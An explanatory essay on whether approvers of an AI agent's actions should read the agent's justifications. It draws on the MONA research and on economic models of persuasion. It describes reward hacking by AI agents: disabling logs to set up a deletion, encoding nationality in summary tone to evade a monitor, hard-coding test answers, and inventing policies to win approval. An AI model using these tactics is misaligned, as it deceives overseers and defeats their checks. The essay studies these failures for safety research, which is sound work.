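# Whether Overseers Should See an Agent's Own Justifications When Approving Its Actions

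## How step-level approval works and what the approver can be shown

In step-level approval, a person or a second model (the approver) rates an AI agent's actions before they take effect. An agent is a language model that carries out tasks by running commands, editing files or sending messages. During training, the rating serves as the agent's reward, the number that training is designed to increase. In day-to-day use, the rating determines whether the action goes ahead.

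The approver has to judge an action before it happens, often knowing less about the details than the agent does. A good explanation from the agent may point out a consequence that the approver would have missed. But where the approver's rating is also the reward, training strengthens whatever wording wins approval, whether or not it informs the approver. The system's designers therefore have to decide whether the approver should read the explanation at all.

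Suppose an agent that maintains a company's database proposes to delete a table and tells the approver that nothing has read it for ninety days. This claim may be false, or it may be true but irrelevant if the accounts department opens the table once a year to prepare a tax return.

### How ratings become behaviour

In reinforcement learning, the agent tries an action, the action receives a score, and the training procedure adjusts the model so that high-scoring actions become more likely in similar situations. If deleting the table scores 0.9 and leaving it alone scores 0.4, the adjusted agent will be more likely to delete similar tables. The training procedure uses only the score, not the approver's reasons for giving it.

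A step is the unit that the approver rates with a single number. In *MONA*, a Google DeepMind paper by Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), a step can end wherever the agent receives a reward, or a response from its surroundings that it could react to. One turn of a conversation is a natural step, as is one web request or, here, one database command. A designer could also have the approver rate forty commands as a batch, which would make the batch the step. Farquhar and colleagues advise designers to make the step no larger than the approver can evaluate accurately, and safely smaller than the agent would need to do unacceptable harm in one go.

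Ordinary reinforcement learning, by contrast, credits each step with the rewards that come after it as well as its own. This is how a chess program learns to give up a piece for a later win, and an agent can learn in the same way to set up conditions that will earn it good ratings. Suppose the database agent is rewarded for clearing out unused tables, and the approver checks the access log before rating a deletion. The agent could switch off logging for a table, wait until the log shows no recent use, and then propose deleting the table.

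With invented ratings, switching off the logging looks odd and gets 0.2, but the deletion that follows looks well founded and gets 0.9. Leaving the logging on gets 0.5, but the deletion then gets only 0.3 because the log shows monthly reads. Ordinary reinforcement learning adds up the ratings, so it reinforces switching off the logging before the deletion, which totals 1.1 instead of 0.8.

Farquhar and colleagues call this multi-step reward hacking. An undesired strategy earns a high total reward, and at least two of its steps are necessary for that total, though neither would be enough alone. Single-step reward hacking needs only one undesired action with a high rating. For example, the agent might claim there have been no reads for ninety days when the log shows one last week.

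### Rating a step before anyone sees the result

In the logging trick, the approver rated every step honestly, and the problem came from adding up those ratings. The proposal is therefore to stop passing later rewards back to earlier steps, and to rely on the approver's own forecast for the foresight that the agent then lacks.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, described an early form of step-level approval in a December 2014 essay, also available on Arbital as *Approval directed agents*. He imagined an agent, Arthur, that estimates how highly a human overseer, Hugh, would rate each possible action after considering it at length, and takes the action with the highest estimate. Christiano noted that the weaker of Arthur and Hugh limits this arrangement, since an action has to look good to both.

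In one of Christiano's examples, Arthur thinks a bridge has a 1 per cent chance of collapsing and believes that Hugh knows for certain whether it will. If Hugh always rates the best action 1 and every other action 0, Arthur expects a rating of 0.99 for driving across, so he drives. Hugh could rate actions in a way that avoids this, but Christiano thought this would be easier if Hugh understood what Arthur was thinking and why.

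By 2022 a closely related idea was circulating under the name process-based supervision. Ought's *The spectrum* (2022) illustrates it with an AI adviser on business decisions. Developers could train the adviser on business returns, so that it favours actions that look good in hindsight. Or they could train it to favour actions that look good in advance to a human supervisor, who has AI tools to help evaluate them thoroughly. Ought preferred the second approach for two reasons. Outcome data are expensive or impossible to gather for long tasks, such as forecasts over decades, and an agent cannot game an outcome measure that plays no part in its training. Ought also sketched a system in which one component suggests an action and gives its reasoning, while another looks for errors before anything takes effect.

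Karnofsky (2022), in *How might we align transformative AI if it’s developed very soon?*, discussed process-based systems as one way a company on the verge of very powerful AI might train it safely. Byrnes, in *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision”*, later set out Karnofsky's version as a procedure. The agent thinks for a while with no access to the internet or to people, then prints a proposed step, which may be as specific as an email to send or a command to run on a server. For a small share of proposals, the trainers freeze everything and judge how reasonable the step looks, without carrying it out. They then update the model, but only on what it did since the previous step.

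In this version, the agent could brainstorm for five hours in a way that no human can follow, and the auditors would still judge only the printed proposal. (Byrnes thought Ought's version relied instead on limiting how much opaque computation happens between visible steps.) He was sceptical of the whole approach and suspected that a very capable AI under these rules might be unable to do anything significant. In January 2025 he added a note that the idea was now also called MONA.

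### The MONA objective

MONA stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. The optimisation is myopic because training looks no further than the current step. The approval is not, because the approver does look further and puts a forecast into the rating. Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the step $a$ that maximises

$$r(s_i, a) + \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j=i+1}^{T} \gamma^{\,j-i}\, r(s_j, a_j)\right]$$

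where $s_i$ is the situation at step $i$, $r$ is the reward and $T$ is the last step. The factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, shrinks rewards that lie further off, and $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average over the ways things might go. MONA drops the whole sum over later steps and maximises

$$r^{I}(s_i, a) + r^{A}(s_i, a)$$

Here $r^{I}$ is the immediate reward and $r^{A}$ is the approval reward, the approver's estimate of how much the step improves the prospects for the rest of the task. David Lindner, a co-author of the paper, told podcast host Filan that the immediate reward mostly scores results achieved, so it is often zero for intermediate steps. Most of the guidance for those steps comes from the approval reward.

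With the invented ratings from the database example, an agent trained with MONA gets 0.2 for switching off the log and 0.5 for leaving it on, and the 0.9 that might follow doesn't count towards the logging step. The agent therefore learns to leave the log on. This works even if the approver doesn't recognize the trick, as long as they rate switching off the log as less useful than leaving it on. Lindner expects approvers to usually give such steps the lower rating, because the groundwork for a multi-step hack tends to look weird for the task at hand.

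Farquhar and colleagues also state the difference as a theorem about incentives. An agent has a control incentive over a quantity if it could raise its score by controlling that quantity directly. Ordinary reinforcement learning creates these incentives over every later situation and reward, while MONA limits them to the current situation, the immediate reward and the approval. Because approval is included, an agent can still raise its score with a single misleading step, so MONA does not address the false claim of ninety days.

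Rating every step is not enough either. Researchers also do this in process supervision, for example in mathematical problem-solving, but if training adds up the ratings as usual, the agent learns a process that looks good and also gets a high total in ways nobody notices.

The agent's capability depends on the approver's foresight. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval equals the reward an expert would collect after the step, a perfectly trained agent does at least as well as the expert. It can do better because it can choose steps the expert might never have thought of. But it will not learn steps whose value the approver cannot see. Their example is move 37 in the second game between the Go program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol, which top players first took for a blunder but which turned out to be brilliant. They accepted this limitation for future systems whose plans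 humans could no longer follow, and wrote in January 2025 that systems at the time probably did not need the method.

The construction works only if the approval does not depend on observing what the step led to. Suppose the approver waited a month before rating the logging step, then rated it by how the clean-up had gone. The clean-up would have ended with a high-scoring deletion, so the rating would include the 0.9 it was supposed to exclude, and training would be myopic in form only. Farquhar and colleagues saw reward hacking return this way in one of their experiments, on loan applications, when they computed approvals by playing the task out to its end.

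Farquhar and colleagues rank approval methods, from pure foresight to observed outcomes, roughly by safety. In the safest, the approver imagines finishing the job personally and asks whether the step would help. In a slightly more permissive one, the approver predicts how useful the step will be if the agent carries on, without seeing what the agent does next. They used this kind of approval in their main experiments and expect it to be the right choice often. The approver may also hand the forecast to a prediction market or a research team. Simulating outcomes is riskier, and in the riskiest method the approver plays out the real task and computes the reward from the result, which is ordinary reinforcement learning. The rule allows forecasting that takes a lot of time and resources, and they mention that it also allows the agent to explain the step before the approver rates it.

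### The action, the justification and the reasoning trace

Under MONA the approver's forecast is the main channel through which long-range consequences can shape what the agent learns, so it matters what the forecast draws on. An agent produces three kinds of text that an approver might read. In the database case they could look like this:

- The action is the command itself: `DROP TABLE orders_2019;`
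- The justification is what the agent addresses to the approver: "Nothing has read this table for ninety days, so it can go."
- The reasoning trace is what the model wrote while working out what to do: "Storage is nearly full. orders_2019 is the largest table. The log shows no reads, but it only goes back ninety days. Could there be a year-end job? Deleting it would solve the storage problem."

In this invented case, the justification is accurate, but the doubt about a year-end job appears only in the trace. Karnofsky's scheme, as Byrnes described it, separates the private thinking from the printed proposal, and auditors judge only the proposal.

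It is not always clear what counts as the agent's justification. A code comment inside the command ("unused table, safe to remove") is part of the action sent to the database, but it influences a reader as a justification would. The agent did not write the lines in an access log extract, but it may have chosen which ones to paste. Anyone who wants to keep the agent's arguments from the approver has to decide how to handle both comments and extracts.

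### Two kinds of error and four designs

An approver can make two kinds of error. A false approval lets through a step that the approver should have refused, such as deleting a table that the January tax report needs. A false refusal blocks a step that deserved approval, so a table that really was abandoned keeps taking up space. In training, where approvers usually rate steps on a scale, the same errors are rewards that are too high or too low, which make the agent more or less likely to take such steps than it should be. An approver who refuses everything never makes a false approval, so neither error rate is very informative without the other.

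In each of the four designs below, the approver knows the task ("free up storage in the orders database"), the steps so far and the current state of the database, and rates the proposed deletion before it happens. The designs differ in what else the approver reads and when.

| Design | What the approver sees before rating |
|---|---|
| Showing the justification | The command `DROP TABLE orders_2019;` and the agent's message: "Nothing has read this table for ninety days, so it can go." |
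| Withholding | The command alone. |
| Separate verification | The command, the agent's message, and a checker's note: "Database access log, opened directly: no reads in ninety days. The log has no older entries." |
| Independent account first | To begin with, the command alone. The approver or a third party writes down what the deletion would do and whether it looks wise. Only then does the approver see the agent's message, next to that written account. |

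Each row leaves some choices open. The reasoning trace can accompany the message or stay hidden. A system that withholds the message may still show the trace, which would give the approver much of the same argument in a rougher form. Even when the message is withheld, an approver who has time can still check the evidence by opening the log. In separate verification, the checker's note can appear beside the agent's message, as in the table, or replace it. The checker uses evidence that the agent did not write and tests only factual claims, such as whether anything has read a database table in ninety days. The approver still has to judge claims like "It can go."

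## The training incentives for and against showing the justification

When Farquhar and colleagues allow the agent to explain a step before the approver rates it, they warn that explanations can make single-step reward hacking more likely, although the motivation for MONA stays the same.

The motivation remains because MONA only bars the approver from using a step's actual results, and an agent that explains a step beforehand usually has no results to report. An agent with a test environment is a borderline case. If the database agent deletes the table from a copy of the database and tells the approver that every report still ran, the approver is rating a simulated outcome, which Farquhar and colleagues consider riskier than relying on foresight alone.

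### What an explanation adds to the approver's foresight

MONA's approver has to recognise that a step is valuable, not come up with it, and people often recognise a good idea that they would not have had themselves. In his interview with Filan, Lindner said he finds it much easier to judge a research proposal than to come up with one, so he thinks an agent trained on his feedback could become much better at research than he is. A research proposal consists largely of reasons for doing the research, so an approver who reads one is already reading a justification. Someone who saw only the list of planned experiments would find the research harder to judge.

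Go programs have shown that some of what players believed about openings was wrong. Filan, who follows computer Go, said that a person can't see why some of the new moves are sound until they have played out about ten more, in a game that typically lasts 200. An approver who rated only the single move would mark it down, and the agent would not learn it. If the agent also showed the ten moves it had in mind, the approver could follow them and look for better replies. Filan proposed testing how strong a Go program could become if its moves were approved by a model about as strong as a 5-dan amateur, who is a good player but much weaker than a professional. The model might also use some look-ahead.

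Farquhar and colleagues measured the effect of poor foresight in approval in a small grid world. The agent has to push one of two boxes into a hole, and a camera ends the game when it sees a box go in. An agent that first blocks the camera's view can push both boxes in and collect the reward twice. The researchers based the approval on a well-behaved agent's value estimates, with random errors of varying size added. The myopic agent did the job more reliably when the errors were small. With larger errors, it had to count rewards several steps ahead to perform well, and counting further ahead made the camera trick more likely. Even with large errors, the researchers could find a setting in which the agent did the job without the trick.

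Better forecasts therefore help with safety as well as capability, because they let designers keep the agent's own horizon short. But the errors in the grid world were random, and the agent could not influence them. A justification may remove some of the approver's random errors and add others that the agent can learn to influence.

Justifications also contain claims that the approver can check. An approver who sees only `DROP TABLE orders_2019;` has to think of everything that could go wrong, while one who also reads that nobody has used the table for ninety days knows which log to check. If the approver checks it and gives a rating of zero when the claim is false, the agent lowers its reward by making false claims. This deters only the falsehoods that the approver looks for, and the agent can still omit that the log goes back only ninety days.

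### When the agent knows more than the approver

Christiano called the underlying difficulty the informed oversight problem. Arbital's *Informed oversight* describes it for a strong agent B that oversees a weaker agent A. A produces an action $y$ and receives a reward $B(y)$, but B wants $U(y)$ to be high. If $B(y)$ is an efficient estimate of $U(y)$ relative to A, then the best A can do for B is to maximise its reward. Roughly, an estimate is efficient when A cannot predict which way it is wrong. If A can tell that B overrates a certain kind of action, A earns more reward by choosing that kind.

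B can fail to meet this condition even though it is smarter than A. Suppose B asks for an original painting, and A copies one from an obscure catalogue. A knows where the picture came from, but B may never have seen the catalogue and can't tell from the canvas that the painting is a copy.

B could ask A to explain how it made the painting, but an agent rewarded only for approval gains nothing by confessing. In *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations*, Saunders examined Christiano's idea for changing this, which is to have the agent maximise the sum of two rewards, one for B's evaluation of the action and one for how informative the explanation is. Saunders pointed out that these conflict whenever a good explanation would lower the evaluation.

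Suppose, with invented numbers, that the copied painting gets 0.9 if B believes it is original and 0.1 if B knows it is a copy, and that a full confession adds 0.5 for informativeness. The agent gets 0.9 by keeping quiet and 0.6 by confessing, so it keeps quiet. The designer could raise the reward for informativeness, but then the agent may choose actions because they are easy to explain well, even if they are not very good.

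Saunders proposed that B rate each action after reading all earlier explanations but before reading the one for that action. B would reward the explanation separately, and only for information B could not already have worked out. The first copied painting now gets 0.9 for the picture and 0.5 for the explanation that admits the copying. If the agent copies again, B already knows about the catalogue, so it gives the picture 0.1 and the explanation nothing. The agent therefore gains from revealing each trick once. Because every action is a separate episode, the agent has no reason to perform badly in one to benefit a later one.

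The scheme depends on explanations that help B with more than the current painting. Saunders noted that it would make training harder, because each kind of explanation earns a high reward only once. An agent might also be able to carry out a deception well before it could explain it, and some deceptions may have no explanation that helps B recognise similar cases. B still has to judge how informative an explanation is, and the agent could learn to write explanations that only sound informative.

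Some explanations are also too hard for the approver to follow. In 80,000 Hours' *Paul Christiano on how OpenAI is developing real solutions*, Christiano imagined an AI that proposes a particle accelerator design and supports it with an inscrutable argument about physics. People can approve the design and see whether the consequences are good, or they can refuse and permanently give up much of what the AI could do. MONA's approvers have to rate the design without seeing the consequences. If they can't follow the physics, they can give the design a low rating or go by how convincing the argument sounds.

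### Training can improve the wording alone

Theorem 3.1 in the MONA paper, on control incentives, shows why it matters whether a justification sounds convincing. Approval is among the few things that a MONA agent still has an incentive to control, so, as Farquhar and colleagues explain, the agent may try to make a human rater think that the action will have desirable results. The theorem identifies what the agent has an incentive to do, but not how easily training would find that behaviour. They add that removing the incentive for a behaviour doesn't guarantee that it never appears, since a model may have picked it up in some other way.

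A justification gives the agent an easy way to act on this incentive, because the wording can change while the action stays the same. Suppose the database agent proposes the same deletion three times during training, with these messages and invented ratings:

| Message to the approver | Rating |
|---|---|
| "This table looks unused." | 0.5 |
| "Nothing has read this table for ninety days." | 0.7 |
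| "Nothing has read this table for ninety days, and our retention policy requires us to delete it." | 0.9 |

The command and its consequences are the same in all three attempts. If the company has no such policy, training has reinforced a lie. It has probably also made the deletion more likely, because the score applies to both the command and the message. If the approver had seen only the command, all three attempts would have received the same rating, and training would not have favored one message over another.

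The second message also did better than the first, and rightly so, because it gave the approver a relevant fact. Training favours whatever wording approvers respond to, whether it conveys useful information or cites an invented policy. Economists study a similar problem, in which a judge must rely on information from someone with an interest in the verdict. With AI agents, training can also change how persuasive the interested party is, and only experiments can show by how much.

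### Approving an imagined future

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, argued in 2020 that an agent can exploit the approver's foresight even when training optimises only the current step. Filan put the argument to Lindner using Ngo's example of an AI that writes a book. The approver reads the first paragraph, imagines the rest of the book and rates the paragraph by how good the finished book seems. Suppose the book would turn out to be full of pro-AI propaganda. The approver may find the imagined propaganda convincing, or may miss it and see only that the book would sell. Either way, the first paragraph gets a high rating, and training rewards the start of a plan that the approver would reject if they understood it.

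Lindner accepted that such a plan could be optimal under MONA but doubted that training would produce it. He thought the argument assumed a model that already plans far ahead and works against its overseers, whereas training changes a model in small steps, each of which has to be approved on its own.

Filan answered with a story he called really unrealistic, in which small changes are enough. An AI that makes chemicals happens to produce one that is slightly toxic and makes people feel good. The approver imagines taking it, foresees giving it a thumbs-up and so gives it a thumbs-up now. The AI then learns to make the next batch a little more toxic. Lindner did not object to the story on its own terms, but said the outcome reward was leaking into the approval. He also thought that forecasting offers some protection, because an approver who saw a simulation of themselves taking the chemical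 and then approving of it would be more suspicious than one who had already taken it.

They came to describe the danger in much the same way. An approver who doesn't foresee the high reward won't approve the step because of it, and one who foresees both the reward and the bad way of getting it will refuse. The danger arises when an approver can tell that a step will lead to a result that looks good, but can't tell that the route is bad. Lindner thought this combination was unlikely for a person imagining the future, though he agreed it could happen with a prediction market. Farquhar and colleagues give an example involving loan decisions, where traders correctly predict that the agent will score well but don't mention that it will do so by using the applicant's nationality.

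An agent can justify an action by its result without explaining how the action would produce it. For example, an approver who reads "This company structure will double our profits" doesn't learn where the profits would come from, and might refuse if they knew. An agent rewarded for approval will learn to explain this only if approvers mark down justifications that leave it out.

### A model of the trade-off

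A small model can show how much persuasion it takes to cancel the benefit of an explanation. It is purely illustrative, and its numbers are invented. The agent produces 16 candidate steps, and training keeps the one with the highest rating, as a simple stand-in for reinforcement learning. Each candidate has a true value $V$, which varies around zero with a variance of 1. The approver's rating $S$ is the true value plus an error $E$:

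$$S = V + E, \qquad \mathrm{Var}(V) = 1, \qquad \mathrm{Var}(E) = \sigma^2$$

Value and error are independent and follow normal distributions. The ratings then have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1+\sigma^2}$. The largest of 16 draws from a standard normal distribution is 1.766 on average, so the winning rating is on average $1.766\sqrt{1+\sigma^2}$. Only part of that rating reflects true value. Value contributes 1 of the $1+\sigma^2$ units of variance in the ratings, so the expected true value of a candidate with rating $S$ is $S/(1+\sigma^2)$. Multiplying the average winning rating by that share gives

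$$\mathbb{E}[V_{\text{winner}}] = \frac{1.766\sqrt{1+\sigma^2}}{1+\sigma^2} = \frac{1.766}{\sqrt{1+\sigma^2}}$$

Suppose the error variance is 3 when the approver sees no justification. Reading one reduces the approver's ordinary error variance to 0.5. But some justifications are more persuasive than others for reasons unrelated to value, which adds another 0.5. Training then raises the variance due to persuasiveness to 3.5.

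| What the approver sees | Error variance | Average winning rating | Average true value of the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| No justification | 3 | 3.53 | 0.88 |
| Justification, before training | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| Justification, after training | 0.5 + 3.5 = 4 | 3.95 | 0.79 |

At first the justification improves the result by about 40 per cent, but after training the approver would have done better without it. The break-even point is a persuasiveness variance of 2.5, where the total error is 3, the same as without the justification. The standard deviation of persuasiveness would then be about 1.6 times that of the steps' value, which is a large spread. The number of candidates doesn't affect the break-even point, since it changes only the factor 1.766.

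Between the second and third rows, the average winning rating rises from 2.50 to 3.95 while the true value falls, so an overseer couldn't detect the decline from the ratings alone. About 2.76 of the 3.95 comes from persuasiveness. Lowering every rating by the same percentage wouldn't help, because the same candidate would still win.

So far persuasiveness has had nothing to do with value. It might be strongest for the worst steps, since an agent with a good step can often just state the facts. Suppose each point of value that a step lacks adds $b$ points of persuasiveness, and write $\tau^2$ for all the error variance that is unrelated to value. The formula becomes

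$$\mathbb{E}[V_{\text{winner}}] = 1.766\,\frac{1-b}{\sqrt{(1-b)^2+\tau^2}}$$

If $b = 0.5$ and the total persuasiveness variance stays at its pre-training value of 0.5, half of that variance comes from the link with value, so $\tau^2$ is 0.75 and the average true value of the winner is 0.88. This removes the entire benefit of the justification, even though training has not yet made the agent more persuasive. If training then raises the persuasiveness variance to 3.5, the average true value falls to 0.44. With $b$ above 1, the approver would do worse than by picking at random.

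Good steps could instead be easier to argue for than bad ones. In that case, with $b = -0.5$, the winner's average value falls from 1.53 before training to 1.08 after it, but showing the justification is still better than withholding it, even at the higher level of persuasiveness. The effect of showing the justification therefore depends as much on how persuasiveness relates to value as on how strong it is.

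If training makes every justification more convincing by the same amount, choosing the best of 16 hides the change because the ranking stays the same. The change matters, though, when someone has to approve or refuse each step. Suppose they approve every step rated above 1, the error variance is 1, and steps with a true value below zero should be refused. About 24 per cent of steps pass, and 12 per cent of those are false approvals. If every rating rises by one point, half of all steps pass, and a quarter of those are false approvals.

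### Persuasion inside the action

Withholding the justification stops the agent from arguing its case in a separate message, but code comments stay in the action, and so do file names and the messages attached to code changes (commit messages). All of these can make a step look better:

- `DROP TABLE orders_2019; -- unused, checked with accounts`
- `rm backups/old_duplicate_safe_to_delete.sql`
- a commit message that reads "Remove dead code, no change in behaviour"

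A system could automatically strip comments from a command before showing it to the approver, because they don't affect what the command does. File names are harder to neutralize. Replacing `old_duplicate_safe_to_delete.sql` with `file_17.sql` removes the persuasion, but doing the same to `customer_passwords.sql` hides the best reason to refuse. Commit messages are also part of the work, since later programmers rely on them. If the action is an email to a customer, the approver has to read the whole text to judge it.

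MONA's protection here also depends on the size of a step. An agent could rename a table to `tmp_unused` in one step and propose deleting it in the next. As with switching off the log, MONA gives the agent no reason to set this up. But if the approver rates both commands together as a single step, MONA no longer protects against this.

In the model, the error variance is 3 when the approver sees no justification, and text inside the action, such as comments and names, adds to it. If training adds one unit of variance through this text, the average true value of the winner falls from 0.88 to 0.79, which is no better than when the approver sees the fully trained justification. Training might well add this variance, because when the approver can't see the agent's message, the action's own text is the only wording that can affect the rating.

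Farquhar and colleagues' loan experiment shows that training can introduce this kind of influence into an agent's work. An agent based on Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash rewrote each loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it based only on the rewritten text. A monitor penalised mentions of nationality, even implicit ones. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70 per cent of the time.

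With ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent scored higher than it could have without using nationality, and the monitor found almost nothing to penalise. The agent conveyed nationality through the tone of its summaries. In one pair of applications, identical except for nationality, the applicant earned $61,468 a year and spent $61,113. The agent described this as a very low debt-to-income ratio when the applicant was Welsh, but when the applicant was English, it wrote that they had very little disposable income and that this needed careful consideration.

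That agent also read its own summaries, so it could have developed a private code between the two steps. In the variant where Farquhar and colleagues computed approvals by playing the task out, a separate model, which training did not change, made the decision. The agent still learned to convey nationality through the sentiment of the summary, and the separate model's decisions followed it. Approval in this variant came from the result of the decision, so no approver was persuaded about the summary itself, but the agent swayed its reader through tone alone, without adding a justification. When the original monitor gave approval, the MONA agent gained nothing by slanting its summaries, and nationality did not affect its decisions.

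An agent can also earn an undeserved rating without persuading anyone. In another of their experiments, the agent wrote tests for a programming problem and then code to pass them. Sometimes the code just checked for each expected input and returned the expected answer. Lindner told Filan that they prevented this with a penalty on long solutions. Withholding a justification would have made no difference, because the score depended only on the code's length and whether it passed the tests.

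## When a judge gains by listening to an interested party

Economists model situations like the approver's as a game between a speaker, who knows the facts and wants a particular decision, and a listener, who makes it. In the models below, the listener knows what the speaker wants and draws correct conclusions from whatever the speaker says or leaves out. The listener's gain then depends mainly on what the listener can check.

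### Claims the listener cannot check

In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) studied cheap talk, the economists' term for claims that a speaker can make freely and a listener can't verify. They looked for equilibria, pairs of strategies where neither side gains by changing only its own.

Their best-known example is easy to restate in terms of ratings. A step has a true value between 0 and 1, and every value is equally likely. The agent knows the value, and the approver wants to give a rating equal to it. The agent wants a rating higher than the true value by a fixed amount $b$, its bias. Each side's loss is the square of the distance between the actual rating and the one it wants.

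An agent with a bias of 0.05 can't credibly report a step's exact value. If the approver believed exact reports, the agent would report 0.55 for a step worth 0.50. The approver would expect this and subtract 0.05, so the agent would report 0.60, and so on.

Rough categories can survive, because moving up a category raises the rating by more than the agent wants. Suppose the agent can only say "poor" or "good", and switches from one to the other at a value $c$. The approver gives each word the average value of the steps it covers, which is $c/2$ for "poor" and $(1+c)/2$ for "good". At the border the agent must be equally happy with either word, so the rating it wants, $c+b$, has to lie halfway between the two:

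$$c + b = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{c}{2} + \frac{1+c}{2}\right), \qquad \text{so} \qquad c = \frac{1}{2} - 2b$$

As the bias grows, the agent calls more steps "good". Once the bias reaches 0.25, the border is at zero, so the agent calls every step "good" and the approver learns nothing.

With a smaller bias there is room for more categories. The same condition at each border makes every category wider than the one below it by $4b$, so $N$ categories fit between 0 and 1 only if $2N(N-1)b$ is less than 1. With a bias of 0.05, this expression is 0.6 for three categories and 1.2 for four, so at most three distinct messages survive:

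| True value of the step | Message | Approver's rating |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.133 | "poor" | 0.067 |
| 0.133 to 0.467 | "fair" | 0.300 |
| 0.467 to 1 | "good" | 0.733 |

An agent whose step is worth 0.45 would like the approver to rate it 0.50. If the agent calls the step "fair", the approver rates it 0.30, and if the agent calls it "good", the approver rates it 0.733. The agent says "fair" because 0.30 is closer to 0.50. The approver's average squared error is 0.083 without any message and 0.016 with the three possible messages, so even vague advice from a slightly biased agent removes about four-fifths of the error.

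Crawford and Sobel proved that equilibria take this form much more generally. Under some further assumptions, before the speaker learns the facts, both sides prefer the equilibrium with the most categories, and the listener does better in that equilibrium the closer the two sides' interests are. In a corrigendum, Kono and Kandori (2021) corrected mistakes in the proof that such equilibria exist, and the theorem still holds.

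An agent rewarded only for approval has a much larger bias than 0.05. Its reward is greatest at the highest possible rating, whatever the step is worth, rather than at a rating slightly above the true value, so it will say whatever earns the highest rating. A rational approver should therefore learn nothing from claims they can't check, such as "this is safe". The agent may still tend to be honest because of its earlier training, in which case its claims carry some information, but approval training discourages that honesty.

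### Claims the listener can check

The outcome is very different if the speaker can stay silent but can't lie. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) describes a seller whose box holds between 0 and 100 apples. The seller knows the number and may state it, say something vaguer but true, or say nothing.

A seller with 100 apples says so, because that gets the best price. Buyers can then work out that an unlabelled box holds at most 99, so a seller with 99 also gains by saying so. The same reasoning applies at 98, then 97, and so on, until silence can only mean an empty box. Buyers can reason the same way about vague statements. A buyer who hears "at least six" concludes that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said "at least seven".

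Grossman ruled out lies partly because sellers can guarantee what they say. A diamond seller can promise a refund if an independent party finds that the stone weighs less than stated. When checking is free, buyers treat a claim without such a guarantee as if the seller had said nothing.

In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) proved a similar result for a salesman who may conceal any of several pieces of data but not misreport them. If the buyer responds sensibly to every possible report, the salesman discloses everything that matters to the purchase, because the buyer assumes that whatever is missing is bad.

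Milgrom's game has another equilibrium, in which the buyer resolves to ignore the salesman and the salesman says nothing useful. Milgrom dismissed it because a buyer wouldn't ignore precise and relevant information. A designer who withholds the agent's justifications makes the approver ignore them, and under Milgrom's assumptions this only loses information.

Those assumptions are strong. The buyer has to be able to verify even the statement "I have reported everything I know." Suppose instead that each apple seller has only a 50 per cent chance of knowing what is in the box, and that buyers can't tell who knows. Unlabelled boxes now come from ignorant sellers, whose boxes hold 50 apples on average, and from informed sellers who have too few apples to advertise. Let $s$ be the buyers' estimate for an unlabelled box, as a share of 100. An informed seller stays silent if the true share is below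 $s$, so

$$s = \frac{\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12 + \tfrac12\cdot s\cdot\tfrac{s}{2}}{\tfrac12 + \tfrac12 s}, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad s = \sqrt{2}-1 \approx 0.41$$

Informed sellers with fewer than 41 apples now stay silent and are paid for 41. Ignorant sellers are paid the same price, although their boxes are worth more on average.

An approver has the same difficulty when an agent doesn't mention a test result, because the test may have failed or the agent may never have run it. Unlike apple buyers, designers can record every command the agent runs and show the approver which results it left out. But the agent could then learn not to run tests it expects to fail.

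The approver also needs time to read everything. Milgrom considered a buyer who can take in only a limited number of facts, and found an equilibrium in which the salesman reports the most favourable ones. Suppose a step's value is the average of ten independent test results, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and the approver has time to read only three. The agent reports the best three, whose expected values are 0.91, 0.82 and 0.73. An approver who understands this selection infers that the other seven lie below 0.73 and average about 0.36, and so estimates the step's value at 0.50. An approver who averages only the three reported results estimates it at 0.82.

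Some facts are impractical to communicate. Grossman's example is a doctor who has contributed to research on ulcers. Explaining the contribution properly might require giving the patient four years of medical training. The doctor can easily say "I am the best ulcer doctor in the world", but the patient can't verify it, so the claim is again cheap talk. An agent whose step rests on a long technical argument may be in the same position.

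A natural remedy is to add a second speaker with the opposite interest. Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, found that a sophisticated listener who knows which facts matter and what the speaker wants may not need one. For an unsophisticated or poorly informed listener, competition between speakers is not generally enough to bring out all the relevant information, but it can help if the speakers' interests are sufficiently opposed. A second agent rewarded for finding faults in the first agent's steps would come closer to meeting this condition than one that only proposes a different step.

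### When the listener can check only one fact

Approvers can often check some claims but not all of them. Glazer and Rubinstein (2004), in *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion*, studied a listener who has time for only one check. One of their examples is a consultant who wants a project to go ahead regardless of the facts. The decision maker knows this and can verify only some of the consultant's claims.

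In their first numerical case, two facts each have a score between 0 and 1, and all combinations are equally likely. The listener wants to accept the speaker's request if the scores add up to at least 1. The speaker knows both scores and always wants the listener to accept. A listener who ignores the speaker can do no better than to check the first fact and accept if it scores at least 1/2, which gives the wrong decision a quarter of the time.

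The listener does better by letting the speaker choose the fact. Under the best rule, the speaker points to a fact that scores at least 2/3, and the listener accepts if the check confirms it. Mistakes fall to one in six, and Glazer and Rubinstein prove that no rule can do better in this case. The bar has to be higher than 1/2 because the speaker can pick the stronger of the two facts. Working out the two kinds of error separately gives these shares of all cases:

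| Rule | False approvals | False refusals | All mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the speaker and require 1/2 on the first fact | 12.5% | 12.5% | 25% |
| Ask for both scores and check one at random | 25% | 0% | 25% |
| Let the speaker choose a fact and require 2/3 | 11.1% | 5.6% | 16.7% |

The random check does badly here because a speaker with a weak case can tell the truth about one score and inflate the other, and escapes detection half the time. Random checking works better when neither fact is much evidence on its own. In another example, a lawyer claims that two witnesses contradict each other, and the judge has time to investigate only one. If each witness could have given any of ten equally likely testimonies, the best rule without randomness errs in 9 per cent of cases. A judge who makes the lawyer state both testimonies and then checks one at random errs in 5 per cent.

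No rule eliminates all mistakes. Suppose an employer wants to hire only people who did well in both of their previous jobs, but can call only one former employer. Whichever one the employer calls, a candidate who did well in that job and badly in the other can make the same claim as a good candidate and pass. The employer can avoid this by refusing everyone, but that also rejects the good candidates. Glazer and Rubinstein show that with two facts and one check, the best rule never errs more than a third of the time.

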